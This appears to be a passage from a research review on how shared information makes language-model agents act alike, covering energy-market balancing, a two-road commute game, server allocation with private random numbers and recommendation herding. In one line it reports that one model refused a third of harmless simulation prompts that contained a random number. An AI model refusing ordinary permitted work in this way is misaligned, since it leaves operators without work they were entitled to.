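Despite the dangers described so far, Tolstrup and colleagues argue for publishing more information in their study for the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk. Cheap flexibility that cannot enter the reserve market can respond before the operator activates expensive reserves, but only if its owners know what the grid needs. Without timely figures, passive balancing becomes "random exposure instead of targeted system support", or remains limited to large companies with good forecasts of their own. They also accept that unclear or unstable prices can lead to overcorrection.

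The evidence on delay mostly supports them. European rules allow an operator to wait up to 30 minutes before publishing the imbalance. A figure that old is useless for the current quarter-hour, so passive balancing based on it would largely stop, along with its savings. Fresh data lets companies react to the actual state of the grid. The worst choice appears to be a delay between the two, where companies still act on the data but it may no longer match the state of the grid.

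Staggering the information would be the obvious alternative, since the toy model performs well with it. But none of the studies here tried it on an imbalance price, and it conflicts with a principle that is important in both countries. Elia insists on a level playing field, in which each asset gets the same information to calibrate its reaction. A company that received the price a minute after its competitors would lose money on every sudden change. The operator could rotate the order so that each company is early equally often. Battery owners could also add delays of different lengths themselves, but each would lose revenue by doing so, while everyone would share the benefit.

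The Dutch rule change now under way concerns publication, but its purpose is to stop trading algorithms from following one another's bids, which ACM is concerned can raise prices even without any agreement. At present, TenneT publishes the bid ladder a day ahead and updates it, while providers can revise their bids until 25 minutes before the quarter-hour. ACM's draft decision of 4 September 2026 would require TenneT to publish only after bids are final, and at least five minutes before the quarter-hour begins. The consultation runs until 15 October 2026, and the change would take effect on 1 April 2027. It would stop bidders in the reserve auction from watching each other, which is one of the five sources of correlation.

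The draft would do little about the oscillations. The ladder shows battery owners how steeply the price will rise as the operator uses more reserves, and they would all still receive it before the quarter-hour starts. In the proposal behind the draft, Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel publicatie* (2026), the Dutch grid operators rejected publishing the ladder afterwards or in less detail because companies use it to adjust their production and consumption during the quarter-hour. The minute-by-minute balance delta, which the batteries react to, also stays in place.

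## Fifty AI drivers and two roads: giving agents different information

The Belgian and Dutch battery studies did not test staggered information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested it on language models in a simulated commute. Every morning, fifty agents travel from the same suburb to the same business district, and each picks one of two identical roads. A road that $n$ of the $N$ drivers choose takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes, which is 60 minutes if half choose it and close to 100 if almost everyone does.

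All fifty agents ran on one model, GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning mode off. Each received the rules, its own road and travel time for the past five days, a phrase about how much it disliked slow trips, and the day's traffic broadcast, if there was one. Each agent was also told to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate. Their roads were assigned at random on the first day, and they chose their roads on the remaining 59 days.

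If someone could assign drivers to roads, 25 would take each road and every trip would last 60 minutes, which is the coordinated maximum. If every driver chose by tossing a fair coin, the split would usually be slightly uneven and the average trip would last 60.8 minutes, which is the independent-choice benchmark.

### Four broadcasts

The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of each. The table shows medians over the runs.

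| Broadcast | Average trip | Agents changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 min | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | 66% |
| A tip naming the road that was emptier yesterday | 64 min | 71% |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | 7% |

Without a report, the agents knew only their own recent trips. In one typical run, 21 agents started on one road and 29 on the other, and the split reversed on the second day. Then all 29 on the slower road switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which left 2 agents on one road and 48 on the other. After that, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning. Most of them sat in the same jam each day, so their separate experiences worked like a shared signal.

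Publishing the travel times made the swings smaller, but this benefit depends on the kind of driver that receives them. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers that used a simple learning rule instead of a language model. These drivers usually chose the road they estimated to be faster but sometimes took the other one. Their average trip took 61 minutes without the published times and 91 minutes with them, presumably because the published times pulled all their estimates towards the same values.

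The tip alone came closest to the benchmark because about half of the agents followed it on an average day. Adding one sentence to it made the trip half an hour longer.

### Why the warning freezes the crowd

Suppose Road B was emptier yesterday. Every agent reads this in the morning broadcast, along with a warning that many drivers will probably switch to B. Nearly all the agents stay on Road A to avoid the predicted rush, so the rush never happens. B stays empty, and the agents read the same report and warning the next morning.

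An agent could reason one step further, expect the warning to put the others off B, and so choose B itself. But if all fifty did this, they would crowd onto B. When agents with the same model and nearly the same information follow the same reasoning, they end up on the same road, however many steps they take. An even split requires some difference between them or some randomness in their choices.

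With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If a single driver switched, its trip would take 26.4 minutes, a saving of 68.8. The other 49 drivers would also save a net total of 68.8 minutes, since 46 would save 1.6 minutes each and three would lose 1.6 each. Switching would therefore help both the driver and the group, unlike in the battery market, where owners can profit from responses that harm the grid. The agents fail to spread out because each acts on a wrong prediction of what the others will do.

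More experience did not correct the mistake, as none of the ten frozen runs escaped when Ezaki and colleagues continued them to day 100. In groups of twenty, agents switched after only about 3% of slow days, and the few that reached the empty road almost always went back the next morning. In one run that the researchers examined, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, and 55% mentioned their own slow trips. These reasons are generated text and may not reflect how the model chose.

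Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, though only 13% of agents took the road with the shorter time. Adding the same times to the bare tip lengthened the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, because 82% of agents now followed the tip. The warning's wording also affected the results. A more forceful version put almost everyone on one road, one paraphrase left the average trip at 95 minutes, and another lowered it to 83.

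An operator who had caused such a freeze could end it quickly, after one more bad morning. In five runs, the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31. That day, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier the day before, so the jam moved to the other road and trips took 94 to 100 minutes. From day 36 to day 50, average trip times were between 67 and 74 minutes. Because the change both removed the warning and added travel times, the test does not show what removing the warning alone would do.

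### A biased average and variation

Let $p$ be the share of drivers on Road A. The average trip is each road's travel time weighted by the share of drivers on it:

$$T = p(20+80p) + (1-p)\,[20+80(1-p)] = 60 + 160\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

Now let $f$ be the share of drivers who choose the road that was emptier the day before. That road is either A or B, so $f$ equals $p$ or $1-p$, and its squared distance from one half is the same in both cases. Averaging over the days and splitting the mean square into two parts gives

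$$\bar T = 60 + 160\left[\left(\bar f-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)\right]$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$. Days that follow an exact tie drop out, since neither road was emptier. This is the same split into a wrong average and variation that applied earlier to a grid in need of a given number of megawatts. For fifty coin tosses, the first term is zero and the variance is 0.005, which accounts for the 0.8 minutes above the optimum.

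| Broadcast | $\bar f$ | Minutes lost to a biased average | Minutes lost to variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.96 | 34 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | 0.69 | 6 | 5 |
| Tip | 0.54 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip plus warning | 0.04 | 34 | 0.2 |

The agents without a report and the warned agents both lose 34 minutes, but through opposite errors. Nearly all the agents without a report head for the emptier road, so the jam moves every day, while nearly all the warned agents avoid that road, so the jam stays where it is. Compared with the tip alone, the warning removes almost all of the variation but introduces a bias that wastes far more time.

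By the correlation formula from the first section, the warning made the agents more independent, even though it lengthened their trips by half an hour. The correlation between agents in following the tip is roughly 0.09 under the bare tip and 0.01 under the warning, where an average rate of 4% already accounts for nearly all of their agreement. The correlation also depends on which action is measured: without a report, it is near zero for chasing the emptier road but about 0.85 for taking Road A. An operator who monitors only one correlation figure could easily miss the problem, so the average response needs monitoring too.

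### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues then warned some agents and gave the others yesterday's travel times. The table shows the results for groups of twenty. The middle columns show what would happen if each agent behaved every day as it did on average when all agents received the same message.

| Agents warned, of 20 | Expected share choosing the emptier road | Expected trip | Observed trip |
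|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 66 min | 71 min |
| 5 | 53% | 60 min | 65 min |
| 10 | 37% | 63 min | 69 min |
| 15 | 20% | 74 min | 80 min |
| 20 | 4% | 94 min | 95 min |

Warning a minority helps because the two groups err in opposite directions. About 70% of the agents with travel times choose the emptier road, which is too many, but only 4% of the warned agents do. If a share $x$ of the agents is warned, the average is right when

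$$(1-x)\cdot 0.695 + x\cdot 0.038 = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.30$$

Groups of fifty had their shortest trips, 63.5 minutes, when 12 agents (24%) were warned. That is about 8 minutes shorter than when every agent received travel times, but barely shorter than the 64 minutes when every agent received the bare tip, so a well-chosen common message did about as well as staggering.

The observed trips are also longer than expected, by about 5 minutes when five of the twenty agents are warned. Staggering corrected the average but left much of the daily variation. If each of the twenty agents chose a road by an independent coin toss, trips would take 62 minutes. The next section looks at private random numbers as a way to get closer to that.

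The right share depends on how strongly each group reacts. If a share $a$ of the unwarned agents and a share $b$ of the warned ones choose the emptier road, the average is balanced at

$$x = \frac{a-\frac12}{a-b}$$

This works only if $a$ is above one half and $b$ is below it. Four runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggest that roughly 86% of these agents choose the emptier road when they see travel times, and about 13% choose it when warned. The balanced share would then be close to one half instead of 30%. This is a rough estimate from pooled runs that nobody has tested, but it shows that an operator would have to know which models drivers use and remeasure those models' reactions after every update.

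Fairness matters less at the best share of warned drivers, because the drivers then split evenly, both roads take an hour, and it makes little difference who received the warning. If most drivers are warned, the few given travel times presumably find the empty road more often and gain at the others' expense. Elia's principle of equal information would count against such a scheme.

### Other models and reasoning

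The researchers repeated the tip and the warning with other models, and with reasoning turned on, so that the model worked through the problem before answering. In each run, all fifty agents used the same model. The figures are means over five runs.

| Model | Trip with tip | Trip with warning | $\bar f$ with tip | $\bar f$ with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 min | 94 min | 0.56 | 0.04 |
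| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 min | 70 min | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 min | 75 min | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 min | 78 min | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 min | 90 min | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 min | 88 min | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 min | 83 min | 0.24 | 0.13 |

In every row except GPT-6 Luna with reasoning, the warning made agents avoid the emptier road more and lengthened the average trip, though the size of the effect varies greatly. Claude and Gemini already avoided the road under the bare tip, so the warning had less room to lengthen their trips. For Claude, the warning added 12.5 minutes of bias but removed 9.8 minutes of variation, and for Gemini it added 10.7 and removed 5.4.

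Reasoning prevented the complete freeze in GPT-5.4 mini but had the opposite effect in GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. At its default reasoning setting, Luna froze in all ten runs, with or without the warning. When given only the tip, 88% of its stated reasons in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. Luna appears to have inferred the warning's content on its own. A message that works well with one model can therefore fail when drivers upgrade to the next, and more elaborate reasoning does not help if every agent reasons the same way.

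### People on the same roads

People did much better than GPT agents with the same broadcasts. Twelve groups of twenty participants played for 40 rounds and could earn a bonus for short trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about the same as if they had chosen roads by coin toss. Groups of twenty GPT agents took 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

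The participants differed from one another far more than the agents did. Some followed the tip on most days, others mostly avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the session. On average, they followed it 51% of the time. These lasting differences are a plausible reason for the balance, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. The comparison is also slightly uneven because only the agents were instructed to anticipate how others would react.

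Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and GPT agents in 24 groups of twenty, all with the tip and warning.

| Agents among 20 drivers | All drivers | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min |

The agents almost always avoided the tipped road, and the people increasingly took it. With 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time. They did this without knowing how many of the players were automated. When asked at the end, they gave average estimates between 63% and 69%, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

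If all 15 agents take one road, the five people do best by taking the other. The agents then need 80 minutes, the people 40, and the average is 70. The observed average of 71 shows that the people adapted nearly as well as they could, and only the agents could have shortened the trips much further. The evidence for the trend is fairly good, since every group with 15 agents was more lopsided than every group with 5 or 10. The reported significance level is less certain because it depends on treating groups recruited on the same evenings as independent.

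The agents carried no passengers, so the 80 minutes are so far only a score in a game. In real traffic, people who let an agent choose their road would lose the time. For instance, a passenger's trip could take 37 minutes longer than that of a neighbour who chose the road personally. With ten agents, the average of 62 minutes looks nearly perfect, although the agents already take 9 minutes longer than the people. A road authority or software company that tracks only the average would miss this gap, and passengers might miss it too, since they see only their own trips. If passengers did notice, they could stop delegating, which would also help those who continued.

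### The same state in different words

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) changed only how information was described to the agents, whereas the experiments so far changed the information itself. Seventeen agents sit at different positions on a circle. In each of 100 steps, each agent reads where the others are relative to itself and chooses to advance, stay or move back. It has no goal and no instruction to align with the others.

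Some groups read a six-number summary of the broad pattern of positions. Others read a histogram of how many agents are in each of 24 sections of the circle. Both come from the same data, but the summary leaves out detail. The researchers counted a group as aligned if it ended with a score of at least 0.9 on a measure that equals 1 when all positions are identical.

No format was safe for both models. With GPT-5.4 mini, the summary aligned the agents in all twelve runs in which their choices drew them together, and the histograms never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern. When each choice moved an agent by the larger of two distances, two versions of the histogram each aligned the agents in all six runs, and the summary never did. With the smaller distance, Claude's results showed the same pattern less clearly.

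GPT's choices also depended on how the information was presented, so missing detail cannot be the whole explanation. The two histograms contained the same values and differed only in how they labelled the sections, yet GPT responded to them differently when given identical positions. The difference was about three times as large as the variation between repeated measurements. Putting the summary's numbers in a table or adding irrelevant text also changed GPT's choices, even though the numbers stayed the same.

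This suggests that an operator could stagger information without withholding any, by sending everyone the same facts in several formats. That would avoid some of the objections to a favoured group. Nobody has tested such a mixture. The study used one format for all agents in a group, and it tried the table and the irrelevant text only on fixed positions, not on agents that react to one another. GPT and Claude also gave opposite results, so a format chosen to make one model's agents act less alike could make another model's agents act more alike.

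### Route advice in real cities

All of these agents chose between a few abstract options rather than driving on a road network. Real cities have many unequal routes, drivers who leave at different times, and congestion that takes time to form. There is some evidence from such settings, but it concerns navigation services, not language-model agents.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying the share of drivers who followed routes obtained from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with small random deviations. When everyone followed one service, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome.

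In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions were often lowest when only some drivers used a navigation service, a pattern similar to that in the partial-warning experiment. The best share was 70–80% in Florence and ranged from 20% to 70% in Rome, where emissions were about 9% higher when everyone used Bing Maps than when no one used a service. Concentrating traffic does harm mainly where the favoured roads are already full. In Milan, by contrast, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them, apparently because they moved traffic to major roads that had been lightly used.

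Letting drivers choose among several services gave similar results. On average, the services' routes for the same trip overlapped by 76%, so having different providers did not guarantee much variety in routes. The study measured emissions, not travel time, and used the services' advice for typical traffic, so it does not show how drivers would react to live reports.

A 2015 trial in Amsterdam tested varied route advice on actual drivers. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) describes an app that took into account each route's spare capacity and the advice already given to other drivers. When its forecast showed the fastest route filling up, the app sent some users another way, which made their trips up to 3 minutes longer. Some users preferred a reliable or comfortable route to the fastest one, so some of those diverted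 may not have minded the extra time.

Almost 20,000 people used the app at least once, and drivers followed its route advice on about half the trips that the researchers could evaluate. Even on the busiest days, the app logged little more than 3,000 trips, far too few for any effect to stand out from the normal variation in traffic. Congestion was also growing with the economy. The trial shows that many drivers will accept such advice, but it doesn't show that the advice shortens their trips.

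For larger numbers of users, there is only a model estimate, in which total delay would have fallen by 2.4–3.4% if 10% of drivers had received such advice before departure, and by 21–31% if 90% had. The estimate assumes that every user complies, twice the rate in the trial. It also compares users with drivers who rely on average travel times from the past two months, so some of the gain probably comes from fresher information rather than from spreading the traffic. *Impact of stakeholder cooperation for centralized route guidance*, which models traffic on Milan's ring roads, also found larger benefits when more drivers complied and when road authorities and navigation companies cooperated closely. With that cooperation, someone knows how many drivers are already on their way to each road, which was not the case for the fifty agents.

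## AI agents and a recovered server: giving each agent its own random number

In the road game, staggered information corrected the average split between the two roads but left much of the daily variation. Giving each agent a private random number is a more direct way to make agents act differently when they run on the same model and read the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, by the researchers who studied the road game, tests this method on language-model agents that compete for two servers.

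Each of 16 agents has one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent can send its job to a large server or a small one, or wait. The small server completes two jobs per round. The large server completes six, but it is down for the first two rounds. If a server receives more requests than it can complete, a lottery decides which ones it completes, and the other agents can try again in the next round. All agents read the same status report, which is two rounds old, so it still lists the large server as down in rounds three and four, after the server has recovered. The agents cannot communicate. Each is told to complete its own job and is given no goal for the group.

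To do well, a group has to discover that the large server is back, act on that, and divide its requests between the two servers. The main results are about the last step.

### Nine jobs and one round

The researchers scripted the first three rounds so that every group would reach the last one in the same state. In the first two rounds, their program sent every job to the small server. In the third, it sent one job to the large server and the rest to the small one. This completed seven jobs and left nine for the last round, when the large server could take six and the small one two, so at least one job had to miss its deadline.

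The nine remaining agents share the same history of three rejections by the small server. In the main tests, they have also read that the large server, once it recovers, has a capacity of six and stays up. Some groups also receive a success record, which is a notice that the large server completed a job in the previous round. Together, these facts imply that the large server is working now, despite the old report.

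If $m$ of the nine agents choose the large server and the others choose the small one, the number of completed jobs is

$$C(m) = \min(m,6) + \min(9-m,2)$$

This gives 8 if six or seven agents choose the large server, 7 if five or eight do, and 6 if all nine do. The coordinated maximum is therefore 8. For the independent-choice benchmark, let every agent choose the large server with probability $p$. The expected number of completed jobs is

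$$E[C] = \sum_{m=0}^{9}\binom{9}{m}p^m(1-p)^{9-m}\,C(m)$$

Trying out values of $p$ gives a maximum of about 7.40 at $p \approx 0.74$. Even at this probability, the agents fill both servers only 54% of the time.

Crowding onto the large server is not in an agent's own interest. If the other eight all go there, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success if it joins them, but would certainly succeed at the small server. Suppose all nine agents know the numbers, choose at random and care only about their own jobs. They are in equilibrium when both servers offer the same chance of success, which happens at $p = 0.81$. The group then completes 7.29 jobs on average, so selfishness alone would reduce the average by only about a tenth of a job.

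### Five models with the same good news

The researchers ran 24 groups for each model and condition. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the last round.

| Model | No success record | Success record | Success record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
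| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |

With the success record, four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their requests to the large server and completed about six jobs. Gemini instead sent 147 of its 216 requests to the small server, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and completed fewer than five. No model reached the benchmark of 7.40. Sol and Opus reasoned before they answered but still crowded the large server.

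The record still helped Sol a lot, which otherwise sent almost everything to the small server. It made little difference to Luna and Haiku. Without it, about half of their agents already chose the large server, so uncertainty about the recovery had spread them out to some extent.

As with the warned drivers, the loss comes from a wrong average, not from correlation. Even in conditions where choices varied, the researchers could use the average choice frequencies and assume independent choices to predict the number of completed jobs, with an average error of less than 0.06 jobs. The agents share the wrong average because they all read the same prompt.

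Adding a fact to every agent's prompt does not reliably correct the crowding. When the researchers added that nine agents remained, which made the excess demand plain, Haiku still chose the large server every time. The share of Luna's requests that went to that server rose from 71% to 92% with one layout of the status report and fell from 100% to 80% with another.

### The same numbers in different groups

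A private number could help because it makes agents differ, or merely because an unexplained number in the prompt changes how a model behaves. To find out which, the researchers drew 24 random numbers between 0 and 1 and put one in each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. Each number went to nine agents under each condition, so the two sets of prompts were identical and only the grouping differed.

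The table shows completed jobs, with the share of agents that chose the large server in brackets. Every group had the success record.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 (100%) | 5.12 (74%) | 7.25 (73%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 (34%) | 5.50 (66%) | 7.25 (67%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 (100%) | 6.00 (100%) | 6.17 (98%) |
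| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 (100%) | 6.00 (100%) | 6.00 (100%) |

Sol's row shows how much correlation can reduce the number of completed jobs, even when agents choose the large server at the right average rate. With a common number, 74% of Sol's agents chose the large server, which is almost exactly the best probability. Nine independent agents choosing at that rate would complete 7.40 jobs on average, but Sol's groups completed 5.12, fewer than without any number. In 17 of the 24 groups, all nine agents chose the large server. In the other seven, most chose the small one, and the group completed only two to four jobs. Giving each agent a different number left the average rate almost unchanged but made the agents' choices differ within each group.

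Sol seems to have used a rough threshold to turn its number into a choice. In a separate test, it never chose the small server when the number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Completions rose from 6.00 to 7.50 in that test. Results slightly above 7.40 come from lucky draws and would not last over many more groups.

Where it works, the random number adds almost no overhead, since agents need no communication and lose no time. But whether it works depends heavily on the model. Haiku ignored the number completely, and Luna almost completely. Opus refused to answer 72 of 216 requests that contained a number. The simulation treats a refusal as waiting, so groups of Opus agents completed fewer jobs than they did without the number. As with the traffic broadcasts, an operator would have to keep testing each model. Luna's share of requests to the large server,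 for instance, varied between 27% and 52% across tests that used the same prompt without the success record.

### Identifiers as accidental random numbers

Agents in working systems often see numbers already, such as an identifier for themselves or for the record they are processing. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, studied what models do with them. Groups of four agents had a common goal, which was that a third of the group should participate in a task. If a fraction $f$ participates, the group's loss is $(f-\frac13)^2$. When each agent participates independently with probability one third, the expected loss is

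$$\frac{\frac13\cdot\frac23}{4} = \frac{1}{18} \approx 0.056$$

The loss would be 0.007 if exactly one agent participated every time and 0.111 if nobody ever did.

The prompt did not ask for random choices. GPT-6 Sol (an older version than the one in the server experiment) and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually behaved as if they read the identifier as a large number and participated when it was in the lowest third of the possible range. That works well if every agent has its own random identifier. With private identifiers or private random numbers, losses were between 0.041 and 0.051.

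With one shared identifier, the four agents applied the same rule to the same number. Sol's groups were unanimous 91% of the time and Gemini's 88%, against 19% and 22% for independent agents with the same participation rates. The losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19, so the groups did worse than if nobody had ever participated. A group that always acts as one would have an expected loss of

$$\frac13\left(\frac23\right)^2 + \frac23\left(\frac13\right)^2 = \frac29 \approx 0.22$$

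Participation still averaged roughly a third, so an operator who checked only that rate would not notice the problem. Identical prompts alone did not have this effect on Sol. Without an identifier, its groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent choices. Sol and Gemini also tend to make the same choice when given the same identifier, so mixing the two models may do less to reduce correlation.

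Ezaki and colleagues then added an instruction that each agent must participate with probability one third, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the expected 18% and 40%. With the same instruction but no identifier, Sol participated in only 3% of its answers and Gemini in none. These models apparently produce little randomness by themselves, even on request, and need some varying input to base it on.

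Unique identifiers are not always enough. A common type begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their leading digits, which at present put them all in the lowest 1% of the range. With these identifiers, about 95% of Sol's agents and 93% of Gemini's participated, and the losses rose to 0.385 and 0.368, mostly because the average was wrong. Numbering the four agents 1 to 4 failed in another way. Sol's first agent participated in 92% of groups, the second in 2%, the third in all of them and the fourth in 34%.

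Two arrangements worked better. When agents saw both a shared record identifier and their own random identifier, they mainly used their own, and the loss stayed near the level for private identifiers. A private random number was the most dependable input. In all 768 answers, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna participated exactly when the number was below one third. Luna had nearly ignored such a number in the server experiment. In the group task it reasoned before answering and had a target share, and either difference could explain the change. These results come from single decisions in groups of four, so they are better evidence of how the failure arises than of how often it happens in practice.

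### Rules for using the number

An operator can also tell agents how to use the number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* compares two rules that apply once the success record has arrived. The partial rule sends agents with a number below 0.22 (about two in nine agents) to the small server and lets the others decide for themselves. The complete rule sends the same agents to the small server and the others to the large server. The table shows completed jobs for agents that had different private numbers and knew that nine agents remained.

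| Model | No rule | Partial rule | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.38 | 7.46 | 7.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.42 |

Sol and Haiku followed the complete rule exactly, which gave an average of 7.46 with the random numbers used in this test. With fresh numbers, the rule would average 7.37. A threshold of 0.26 would raise this to the benchmark of 7.40, the highest average any threshold can achieve. The agents fill both servers only when two or three of the nine draw a number below the threshold, and independent draws cannot guarantee that.

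The partial rule is less predictable than the complete rule. In an earlier test in which agents did not know how many of them remained, the partial rule raised Haiku's completions from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25. More than half of Luna's agents that were free to decide also went to the small server, leaving much of the large one idle. In the later test, Luna's free agents mostly chose the large server, and the partial rule gave the best result in the table. The complete rule lacks that occasional advantage but produces similar results in all three models.

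Whoever writes such a rule has to know the capacities and roughly how many agents remain. With outdated figures, the rule would complete fewer jobs than possible. If the large server recovered with a capacity of only three, the maximum would be five jobs. The same threshold of 0.22 would complete about 4.5, and a fair coin toss about 4.9. If only six jobs remained, the large server could handle them all, but the rule would lose 0.15 jobs on average because it would sometimes send more than two agents to the small server. These losses are small compared with the two jobs that a group loses when every agent chooses the large server.

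Reaching eight every time requires each agent's choice to depend on the others'. For example, an operator could deal the nine agents nine cards, two of them marked for the small server. But someone then has to know which agents are still waiting, which comes close to assigning the jobs centrally. The researchers suggest a coordinating AI that sees all pending jobs and assigns them one by one, tracking the remaining capacity. They propose comparing it with an ordinary scheduling program that has the same information, but they have not yet done so. Both would still have to work with an old status report.

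### When crowding costs nothing

Let $n$ jobs remain, let the servers take $a$ and $b$ jobs per round, and let $h$ rounds be left. If everyone always chooses the first server, the number of jobs that miss their deadline unnecessarily is

$$G_A = \min\{n,\,h(a+b)\} - \min\{n,\,ha\}$$

The first term is the number of jobs both servers together could finish in time, and the second is the number the first server could finish alone. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, the loss is $8-6=2$. The researchers changed one condition at a time and measured the loss in groups that had the success record but no private numbers.

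| Situation | Predicted loss | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, capacities 6 and 2, one round | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Large server recovers to 3 instead of 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Six jobs instead of nine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds instead of one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luna lost less than predicted in the second case because some of its agents chose the small server. In general, crowding causes no missed deadlines as long as $n \le ha$, meaning the popular server has enough capacity or time for everyone. A uniform response was right with six jobs, and the success record raised Luna's completions from 2.54 to 6.00. With the weaker server, the same record lowered them from 4.71 to 3.75 because it drew too many agents to a server that could take only three.

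The formula counts missed deadlines but not waiting time. When two rounds remained, all nine jobs finished in time, but a crowded group completed six in the first round when eight were possible, so two jobs finished one round later than necessary. Spare capacity can replace measures against correlation, but somebody has to pay for it, and spare time helps only if users can wait.

### Showing agents what others did

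In every test of the last round, agents knew nothing about each other's requests. An operator could publish how many requests each server received, completed and rejected in the previous round. Whether this helps depends on whether the servers are working normally.

The researchers first tested Luna without a server failure, so the large server could take six jobs and the small one two in every round. In each of 12 groups with visible counts, all 16 agents chose the large server first. The ten it rejected all switched to the small server, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting then all went back to the large one. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried the large server again. Every job finished either way, but the counts lengthened the average wait from 0.83 to 1.25 rounds. With a perfect assignment, the average would have been 0.5 rounds.

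But after a failure, the counts can reveal a recovery before the status report does. When Haiku's agents had no description of how the failure might end, they missed 74.0% of their deadlines without the counts and 19.8% with them. In nine of the 12 groups with counts, an agent succeeded at the large server early enough for the others to read about it. In the groups without counts, no agent tried that server while the report listed it as down. Some agents with counts probably tried the large server because they could see that the small one was crowded.

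Counts alone did not help every model. With the shorter of two report layouts, Luna missed 60.9% of its deadlines with the counts and 63.5% without them. The researchers then added a 69-word explanation that the large server might recover and would then stay up. Luna's missed deadlines fell to 6.8% with the counts visible but only to 56.3% with them hidden, so the agents needed to know that a recovery was possible and also to see that it had happened.

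An operator might therefore publish the counts only after a failure, though nobody has tested this. The operator could instead publish only the success record, which shows the recovery but not which server most agents chose. Most models still chose the large server when given this record, so the operator would also need private numbers or an allocation rule.

### Following the crowd

Luna's agents moved away from the server that others had just crowded, but in other tasks, seeing what others chose draws agents towards the popular option. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 168,480 agents on 13 language models. Each agent picked four of 48 newly generated song titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents did this without information about the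 others. In another 16 populations of 720 agents each, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Half of these populations also saw the list sorted by popularity.

The measure of herding compares each song's share of recommendations $p_i$ in a population with visible counts to its share $q_i$ among the independent agents:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The measure is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they diverge. For comparison, the researchers applied it to Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unknown songs. The models' average was about nine times the human value when the list was in random order and about four times when popular songs came first.

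In all 13 models, when lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later shares better than the independent agents' taste did. The gap was largest for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, where later shares had a correlation of 0.998 with the early choices and 0.118 with independent taste. In 15 of 16 human groups, downloads in the second half matched independent taste better than those in the first half. The models showed no such consistent trend, and with sorted lists their average change was close to zero.

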